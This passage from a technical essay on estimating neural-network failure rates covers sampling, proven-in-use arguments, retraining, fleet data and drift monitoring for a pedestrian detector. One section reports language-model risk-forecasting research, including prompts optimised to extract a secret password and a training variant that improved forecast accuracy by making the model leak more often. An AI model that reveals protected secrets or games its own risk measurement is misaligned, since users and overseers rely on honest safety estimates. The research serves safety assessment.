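The cell estimates are all lower than the test errors, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap in the Siemens example to the robustness of the network. Another likely reason is the rule for empty cells. If the network gets every point in an empty cell wrong, its wrong output becomes the "correct" label, and the cell counts as error-free. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which fits the larger gap. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption where a network performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label such regions.

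The upper bounds don't reflect this problem. For the Siemens data, the bound is only 1.002 times the estimate, while the test error is 3.7 times the estimate. If the test points represent the operational profile, the test error is a direct estimate of the failure probability, and an assessor should want a good explanation before accepting the lower estimate.

Images are much harder, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and splitting each value's range in two would produce about 10⁹²⁵ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the operational profile from those. They then evaluate only a random sample of neighbourhoods around recorded images.

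Sampling random points is also an inefficient way to find rare errors within a neighbourhood, so for images they use multilevel splitting, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. For example, an error rate of one in a million becomes six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. With 1,000 samples per step, 6,000 runs of the network can replace several million.

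Proof could in principle replace sampling within a cell. If a proof covers only part of the cell, engineers can cautiously count the rest as errors. But in 3,072 dimensions, a proved region nine tenths as wide as the cell fills only about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its volume, so the estimated error rate is practically 100%.

Dong and colleagues tried the image version on two standard datasets and several applications. The applications included a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage, and a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. For each, they compared an ordinary network with one given adversarial training, which uses images with small disturbances chosen to mislead the network. Adversarial training improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability. But it lowered the wheeled robot's average precision, a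 measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can cancel out the benefit of greater robustness.

This method is useful for comparing networks because test error alone would not show how easily small disturbances cause errors. It provides much weaker support for a low failure rate. The additional tests are slight variations on images the engineers already have, so if no recorded image shows a person in a wheelchair, none of the additional tests will either. The method also assumes that all points in a neighbourhood are equally likely, as if real scenes differed only by random noise in the pixels.

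### Concentrating tests on dangerous cases

Suppose the detector misses only people in dark clothes on unlit roads. Such people make up one pedestrian in 10,000, and the detector misses 2% of them, so overall it misses two pedestrians in a million. Estimating this rate to within 20% takes about 96 misses, which means testing the detector on about 48 million pedestrians in ordinary traffic.

Importance sampling is the formal version of testing dangerous cases more often and reweighting the results. If case x has probability P(x) in real use and Q(x) in the tests, each failure on it counts with the weight

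weight = P(x) / Q(x)

If half of the tests show people in dark clothes on unlit roads, 9,600 tests produce about 96 misses. Each miss has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure probability is 96 × 0.0002 / 9,600 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. This is the correct rate, and estimating it this way takes one five-thousandth as many tests.

*Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states that the method requires Q(x) to be above zero wherever an accident can happen. The example meets this condition because the other 4,800 tests use ordinary pedestrians. But passing all of those tests would show only that the detector misses fewer than about one ordinary pedestrian in 1,600, a limit roughly 300 times the estimated rate. The low estimate therefore depends on the engineers being right that ordinary pedestrians cause practically no misses. A single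 miss in those tests would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate a hundredfold.

Engineers can't arrange thousands of dangerous encounters on real roads, so they usually simulate them. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) tested a complete driving system, including its neural networks, in a simulated highway scenario. Importance sampling made the evaluation 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling in the same simulator. Compared with real-world testing, the speed-up was 10 to 300 times the number of processors. With 1,000 processors, the 3 × 10⁸ hours for ASIL D would shrink to between six weeks and three and a half years. Most of that gain comes from running many simulations at once rather than from choosing scenes by importance sampling.

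A team at the University of Michigan reported much larger gains from choosing which scenes to test. The team used only the safety-critical moments in driving data to train simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations (Michigan Engineering, 2023). A real car then drove among these vehicles on highway and urban test tracks. This evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

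These figures describe how quickly a simulator produces results about simulated traffic. According to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the Michigan work concentrated on moving objects and road geometry, though the approach could extend to weather. That focus suits software that decides when to brake or change lanes. For the pedestrian detector, the critical conditions are darkness, rain and unusual clothing, so the simulated images have to reproduce how these affect a real camera.

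Simulation can't reveal failures caused by conditions the simulator leaves out, however many scenes the engineers run. If one demand in 100,000 involves such a condition, such as glare on a wet windscreen, and the detector fails on it, the simulation will miss a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per demand. Dong and colleagues accept simulation as evidence if its realism is justifiable, it covers enough scenarios, and some real-world testing confirms the results. Real-world tests can confirm the rates of fairly common events, such as hard braking. But confirming a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would take hundreds of millions of hours of real-world testing, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

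### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without failures can still contain near misses. Suppose engineers give each test image a score for how close the detector came to missing the person. If 10% of the images score above 4, 1% above 6 and 0.1% above 8, the share falls by a factor of ten for every two points. If this pattern continues, one image in a million will score above 14. If the detector misses people when the score is above 14, its predicted failure probability is 10⁻⁶, even though no test image scored close to 14.

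*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to predict how often a language model will produce harmful output once people send it far more queries than its developers could test. Each query's score depends on how likely the model is to give the unwanted response. The forecast is a straight line through the highest scores, typically the top ten, with the share of queries on a logarithmic scale.

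*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the forecast error mathematically and shows that the line tends to overestimate risk in typical cases, which is the safer direction for an error. But the line can underestimate risk if the test set happens to lack a rare and dangerous kind of input. The paper demonstrates this with a language model that has to keep a password secret. Prompts optimised to extract the password make up 0.32% of the total. A deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one of them, but a test set of 44 prompts contains none about 87% of the time. The line is then fitted only to the scores of milder prompts, so the forecast doesn't account for the optimised ones.

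Schwarzer and Niekum designed that example to make the forecast fail. They also tried the method on real users' toxic prompts, with eleven language models of very different sizes, and the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven. They didn't test camera networks, but the same thing could easily happen with the pedestrian detector. If the test images show only people on foot, the scores reflect only what makes people on foot hard to detect, so the line can't predict how often the detector will miss people in wheelchairs.

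To fix this, they train the model until its risk follows the line more closely. In the password example, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords not used in training. The training needs a safeguard, however, because one version without it made the forecast more accurate by making the model less safe. The highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

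The training also requires samples of the inputs the model will receive in use, so developers still need to know the operational profile. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggest building test sets from earlier use or from small trial releases. They also propose continuing the forecast after release, updating it with the queries the model receives.

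## When field data supports a failure-rate claim

Customers' cars accumulate driving hours much faster than a test team can. If 100,000 cars have the pedestrian detector and each drives an hour a day, they complete 9 million hours in 90 days. By the zero-failure rule, 9 million hours without a dangerous failure would show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. That bound is 33 times the hardware target for ASIL D, but far lower than any rate engineers could demonstrate with a set of test photographs.

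The failure rate is easy to calculate, but the claim holds only if the manufacturer knows about every dangerous failure in the hours counted and the network and its operating conditions stay the same afterwards.

### The proven-in-use clause of ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) contains a clause on the proven in use argument, which lets a manufacturer reuse an existing component because of its service record in other car models or in another safety-related industry. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the argument is a common way to bypass the standard's development process altogether, though only in exceptional cases.

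The manufacturer counts observable incidents, which are failures reported to it that the component caused and that could have violated a safety goal. It must show with 70% confidence that the incident rate is below a limit that depends on the ASIL. If there are no incidents, the required operating time is −ln(0.3) ≈ 1.2 divided by the limit.

| ASIL | Limit, in FIT | Hours without an incident, 70% confidence | The same at 95% | Time for 100,000 cars at an hour a day (70%) |
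| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 33 years |
| C | 10 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 3.3 years |

The limits for the two lower levels are less certain. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives 100 FIT for B and 1,000 FIT for A. Other accounts of the clause give 10 FIT for B and 100 FIT for A. B then has the same limit as C, as it does in the hardware targets of Part 5.

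A confidence level of 70% is lenient, because a component exactly at the limit would pass 30% of the time. But the ASIL D limit is a tenth of the 10 FIT that Part 5 allows for random hardware failures, so a component with 1.2 billion incident-free hours would meet the Part 5 figure with more than 99.99% confidence. One incident would double the time needed to meet the ASIL D limit, to 2.4 billion hours.

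Braband and Schäbe considered this route for AI in safety-related systems and rejected it. They put the requirement for SIL 4 at 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours. A thousand units running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate that many. They found from experience that such records are hard to build up, and concluded that assessors must analyse the model instead. Carmakers sell far more than a thousand units, so the number of hours is a smaller obstacle for them than the rule about changes.

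If the component or its use has changed, the manufacturer has to analyse the effect of the change before counting the old hours. Morikawa and Matsubara describe the conditions for learned components strictly: the compiled software and the processor chip must be exactly the same, and IEC 61508 expects a record of about a year or longer. They consider proven in use the cheapest and easiest of their five approaches to assuring a network, but it is the only one that rules out retraining. On their reading, the 90-day record is too short, and a retrained detector could not use it anyway. (In February 2026 ISO completed the step that marks Part 8 for revision, but the 2018 edition still applies.)

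### Failures that leave no record

Ladkin and Littlewood require engineers to detect every failure, including those hidden by other failures. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, add that the record must cover all the time in use and show when a unit was out of service. If a third of drivers switched automatic braking off, the fleet's 9 million hours would shrink to 6 million, and the failure rate the data could support would rise to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

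The pedestrian detector fails the first condition badly. Suppose it misses a man who is about to step off the kerb, and he sees the car and steps back. The car logs "no pedestrian", as it would for an empty pavement. If he steps out and the driver brakes in time, the manufacturer learns of it only if the driver complains. Most incidents the manufacturer learns about will be collisions.

If r is the share of dangerous misses that somebody reports, a record of T hours without a report shows with 70% confidence only that

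rate of dangerous misses < 1.2 / (r × T)

If r is one in 1,000, the 1.2 billion hours for ASIL D would support a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour instead of 10⁻⁹. Nobody knows r for a particular detector, and engineers can't learn it from the reports.

Engineers can look for unreported misses in recorded data. Salako and Muhammad explain how to do this for a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The car stores the inputs to each decision, and engineers use what happened next to judge whether the decision was right. In the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, an American field trial of connected cars, the vehicles recorded data ten times a second along with synchronised video, so analysts could sort events into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and correct silence.

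Later images often show that the pedestrian detector missed someone earlier. If the network detects a woman at 20 metres, engineers can trace her path backwards and see that she was already in view at 50 metres. But braking changes what happens next. If the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, she may have been in danger, or she may never have intended to cross. To find out, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on how they expect people to move. Salako and Muhammad leave uncertainty about these judgements out of their calculations.

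Tracing back finds nothing if the network never detects the person. Another sensor or a person watching the video might catch the miss, but reviewing all 9 million hours of video is impractical. If reviewers watch a random 10,000 hours and find no dangerous miss, that sample supports a rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour with 95% confidence. The other 8.99 million hours add little except evidence that misses rarely led to a reported collision.

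### Inputs that differ from past ones

The second condition is that future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical, not just similar, and give an example. Some critical software has a hidden maintenance mode that lets a technician inspect its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches it on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. The developer knows the combination, but a customer evaluating the service record may not. Maintenance is missing from the record because nobody regards it as normal operation.

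Suppose the record contains 10⁸ failure-free hours, which supports a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. In the customer's plant, the combination occurs once in 10,000 hours. The software then fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, over 3,000 times the claimed limit, although the inputs match the old ones in every other respect.

How nearly identical the two distributions must be depends on the failure rate claimed. The failure probability is Σ P(x) · e(x), and e(x) never exceeds 1, so if a share δ of the probability moves from old inputs to new ones, the failure probability can rise by at most δ. A change that affects one demand in 100,000 would therefore raise a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands by at most 1%. The same change could make a rate of one in a billion about 10,000 times higher, so a claim that low requires practically identical distributions.

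The Ariane 5 rocket failed on its first flight in 1996 after its engineers reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 and reduced the testing because of its good record. The new rocket accelerated faster horizontally, which produced a number too large for the software to convert and crashed both the main and backup computers. Schäbe and Braband assume that the unit had worked without error on all 116 Ariane 4 missions. At an hour per mission, that record was too short to support any safety integrity level, and even a much longer one would have been irrelevant to the new flight path.

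A system's users can also change while the system stays the same. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its software errors took effect only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. New operators were too slow to trigger it, so the machine became more dangerous as they gained practice.

Developers may not know everything their software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

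For the pedestrian detector, the obvious changes are in weather and place. Data gathered over 90 days of a Spanish summer provide little evidence of how often the detector will fail in a Norwegian winter. Changes in the camera are easier to overlook. If a supplier alters the lens coating, the images may look the same to an engineer but differ enough to affect the network, and every car built after the change will have the new lens.

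Schäbe and Braband explain why counting failures works for deterministic software. Each error produces its own irregular series of failures. If there are many errors, each rare and independent of the others, the combined series behaves like a Poisson process, in which failures arrive at random at a constant average rate. The zero-failure rule assumes this behaviour. A network whose errors are scattered over thousands of unrelated scenes fits this description better than a program with one wrong sign. But the posters at the bus stops would make failures dependent on each other, and a change of season would alter their average rate.

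A very long record without failures can reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad calculated the confidence of a cautious assessor who isn't sure that successive decisions are independent. This confidence rises at first as failure-free decisions accumulate, but eventually falls and approaches zero, because a very long run without failures could also come from easy conditions that persisted throughout. For the detector, those might be dry roads and long evenings.

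### Reusing part of a record in new conditions

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes using conservative Bayesian inference to count part of an old record, where assessors usually count all of it or none. Its example is a driverless car that has operated in one city through autumn and winter and will continue there in spring and summer. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new conditions are no worse than the old. The paper sets φ at 90% because difficult scenarios make up 14% of the winter traffic and 9% of the summer traffic.

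The claim is that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. Before any driving, the assessor is 80% confident that the car is ten times better than that in each season. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter driving, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. In this example, about 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would have raised confidence as much as the 1,000 winter ones did, and each additional winter scenario would add less.

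That is a modest gain from what looks like the easier direction of change. In the other direction, nobody could honestly claim 90% confidence that conditions were no worse, as the four-input detector showed when its failure probability rose fivefold in winter. Even from winter to summer, the percentages are only indirect evidence, since a scenario that experts consider easy may be hard for the network. (Summer also has low sun, and people in fancy dress at street festivals.)

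### What carries over after retraining

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the detector after its 90 days and sends the new network to all 100,000 cars. If none of the old network's field data carries over, the new network needs another 90 days to support the same rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and by then it is due for replacement. With four releases a year, the claim never improves. To reach the ASIL D hardware target of 10⁻⁸ per hour within each 90-day period, the manufacturer would need 3.3 million cars.

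Schäbe and Braband would normally treat a component as new after even a bug fix. But collecting field data from zero again seems wasteful if the new network differs from the old only by a few thousand added training images. According to *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020), engineers have long used an older product's record to support a newer one, mostly for mechanical and other hardware-only systems.

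Zhao and colleagues derived a formula for how much a new version can borrow. The old version has run for n_A hours without a failure and the new one for n_B. The assessor has confidence θ that the old version met its engineering goal ε, and confidence φ that the new version is no worse. For a claim that the new version's rate is at most p, the confidence is at least

G / (G + B + W)

where the three terms stand for the situations that make up the worst case:

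- G = (φ + θ − 1) · e^(−ε(n_A + n_B)), if both versions just meet the goal
- B = (1 − θ) · e^(−p(n_A + n_B)), if both violate the claim
- W = (1 − φ) · e^(−p · n_B), if the old version was almost perfect and the new one violates the claim

The old record reduces B but not W, because an almost perfect old version would have produced a clean record anyway. Only driving with the new network can reduce W.

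The fleet example uses 9 million hours for n_A and 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for p. It also assumes that the engineers were 90% confident from the start that the failure rate was 100 times lower than p, which is generous for a detector with known errors. The formula then gives the driving needed to restore 95% confidence after the update.

| Confidence that the new network is no worse | Further failure-free driving by the fleet |
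| --- | --- |
| 99% | none |
| 95% | 7 days |
| 90% | 29 days |
| 80% | 53 days |
| 50% | 97 days |

The result depends mostly on φ, which the engineers would probably estimate by comparing the two networks on the same test images. In the earlier example, a retrained detector made 35 errors on 20,000 images where the old one had made 40. It corrected 15 of the old errors and made 10 new ones. Starting from no preference for either network, a simple Bayesian calculation gives 84% confidence that the new one is no worse on images of this kind. With φ at 84%, the fleet would have to drive for another 45 days after the update, half as long as the original trial, even though the new network made fewer errors on the test images.

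Even the 84% is doubtful here, because the test images measure errors that happen once in 500 images, and the claim is about dangerous failures that happen less than once in three million hours. A network could make fewer of the common errors and still fail dangerously more often.

A longer record for the old network doesn't always help. If it had driven 300 million hours without a failure, the figure in the 95% row would rise from 7 days to 34. A network that only just met its goal would have failed about once in that time, so a clean record, which Zhao and colleagues call "too good to be true", suggests that the old network was much better than its goal. In the worst case, this makes it more likely that the new network is the one that falls short.

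Manufacturers can gather evidence before the update by running the new network in the background, or in "shadow mode". The old network still controls the brakes, while the car records any scene in which the two disagree. Salako and Muhammad list shadow-mode evaluation among the stages where their methods apply. In 90 days, the fleet could compare the networks on 9 million hours of real traffic without exposing anyone to the new one, which would be a much better basis for φ than 20,000 photographs. People would still have to judge which network was right in each recorded scene, and the comparison would miss any pedestrian whom both networks overlooked.

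### After a failure, and during a rollout

Networks are often retrained because they failed. Littlewood's rule, described earlier, is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the time since the repair. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that appears to contradict this rule. They showed that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing.

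Under the simple rules for test length, whether it is stricter to start the count again after a failure or keep the failure in the record depends on when the failure happens. To show a failure probability below 0.001 with 95% confidence, starting again takes 3,000 failure-free demands, while a record with one failure takes 4,700 demands in total. If the failure came at demand 500, keeping it in the record means another 4,200 demands, which is stricter than starting again. If it came at demand 2,500, keeping it means only 2,200 more, so starting again is stricter. An assessor could calculate both and require the larger number. Neither method allows for the possibility that a retrained network is worse than the one it replaced.

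Aircraft makers face the same shortage of evidence whenever they introduce a new type. Airbus A320s had made over 62 million flights by 2014, but flight tests before certification might amount to about 1,000. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that initial certification only needs to provide confidence in the first six months with a small number of aircraft, rather than in the whole life of the type. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned this idea into a method for controlling the risk while a new type of system enters service.

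A carmaker could install the retrained detector in 1,000 cars for ten days, then in 10,000 cars for the next ten. At one hour of driving per car per day, the first stage yields 10,000 hours and the second 100,000. If a failure-free first stage were the only evidence, the chance of a failure-free second stage would be 10,000 / 110,000, or about 9%. The aircraft argument avoids this problem because the development process already gives substantial confidence that the software contains no faults. Nobody can have that confidence in a detector with known errors, so its engineers would have to argue that its rate of dangerous failures is very low.

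The small first stage is worthwhile even without such an argument, because it limits the harm. If the new network caused one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, the first 1,000 cars would have about ten such failures within ten days, compared with about 1,000 if all 100,000 cars had received it at once.

### What driverless fleets show about a network

Waymo's driverless taxis have the largest published record of this kind. They had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58 for the human benchmark. The comparison is observational. Waymo estimates the human rate from police crash reports and mileage data for the areas where it operates, so differences in routes, times of day and reporting can affect the result.

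With three events observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark of 58 is exact, Waymo's cars had between 85% and 99% fewer of these crashes. Errors in the benchmark would widen that range, but the human rate would have to be less than a sixth of Waymo's estimate to match the upper end of the interval for Waymo's cars.

Under a 2021 order, American operators also have to report certain crashes to the federal road-safety agency. These reports are useful for studying individual crashes, and they don't depend on what a company chooses to publish. But they don't include the total distance driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

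Waymo's cars have driven for roughly 11 million hours, slightly more than the example fleet's 9 million. Those hours still don't give a failure rate for a single network, because the cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, and a network's miss leads to a crash only if nothing else prevents it.

Suppose a fleet drove 11 million hours without hitting a pedestrian whom its camera network had missed. With 95% confidence, the rate of such collisions is below 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the other sensors, the other road users and luck prevent 9 in 10 misses from becoming collisions, the network's own rate of dangerous misses is below 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If they prevent 999 in 1,000, it could be as high as 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. The crash record would be the same in both cases, so bounding the network's own rate would also require measuring how often the rest of the car catches a miss.

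Ladkin and Littlewood's problem of hidden failures also arises here, except that the engineers deliberately masked the failures by adding sensors. The crash count also includes collisions in which no component failed, such as when a speeding driver hits a stationary taxi. Waymo has also repeatedly updated its software, so the record covers a series of systems rather than the one now on the road.

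Calculating a vehicle's accident rate from a network's failure rate is no easier than the reverse. Salako and Muhammad derive limits on how often a single classifier fails, but they acknowledge that they have no calibrated way to turn these into a rate of accidents per hour or per mile. That would require knowing how often each kind of wrong output occurs in a situation where it matters. The vehicle record is the best evidence for the claim that a driverless taxi is safer than a human driver, but a manufacturer that wanted to put the same camera network into a car without lidar could reuse very little of that record.

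### Monitoring for changed inputs

A measured rate applies only while the inputs keep their distribution, and engineers can check this while the cars are driving. SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues proposed in 2020, is one method for doing so. For the pedestrian detector, it would work roughly as follows:

1. From the reference images, store the distribution of some measured features, such as brightness, separately for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".
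2. In use, collect a batch of recent images and sort them by the network's own output.
3. Calculate a statistical distance between each group and its reference.
4. If the distance is small, go on trusting the network. If it is large, collect more data, switch to a fallback or hand over to a person.

A common distance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. To calculate it for brightness, engineers plot the share of images darker than each level for both the reference set and the new batch, then take the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If each set has n independent images and both come from the same distribution, the gap will exceed about 1.36 · √(2/n) only 5% of the time.

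A dangerous change can be very small, as in the example of the four-input detector. Pedestrians in dark clothes on unlit roads, whom the network overlooks, make up 0.06% of its "no pedestrian" images in summer and 0.94% in winter. This change multiplies the failure probability by five but moves the curves apart by at most 0.0088. The gap exceeds the threshold only when n reaches about 48,000. A car that supplies one independent image every ten seconds would need 133 hours of driving to collect that many, or more than four months at an hour a day. The whole fleet would collect them within minutes, so it makes sense to run the check on pooled data.

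Real winters are easier to detect because the empty roads are also darker. But a monitor that reacted to brightness alone would raise an alarm every evening, even in July. Engineers would have to compare evenings with other evenings and choose features related to the network's errors.

The monitor checks only P(x), the distribution of inputs, so it can't detect whether the outputs are wrong. An alarm therefore shows only that the old measurement may no longer apply; the failure rate may not have risen. If engineers have measured the error rate separately for each condition, they can recalculate the overall rate with the new proportions. For the four-input detector, this would raise the estimate from 0.2% to 1% as soon as the winter proportions were known, without waiting for failures. They could not do this for a condition they had never measured, such as a new type of electric scooter whose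 riders stand in an unusual posture.

Monitoring could also make φ less of a guess. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to derive φ, their confidence that new conditions are no worse, from a measure of how well a set of scenarios represents real operation. Their method does not yet cover changes to the system itself, such as software updates, so it would apply to a move from winter to summer but not to a retrained detector.
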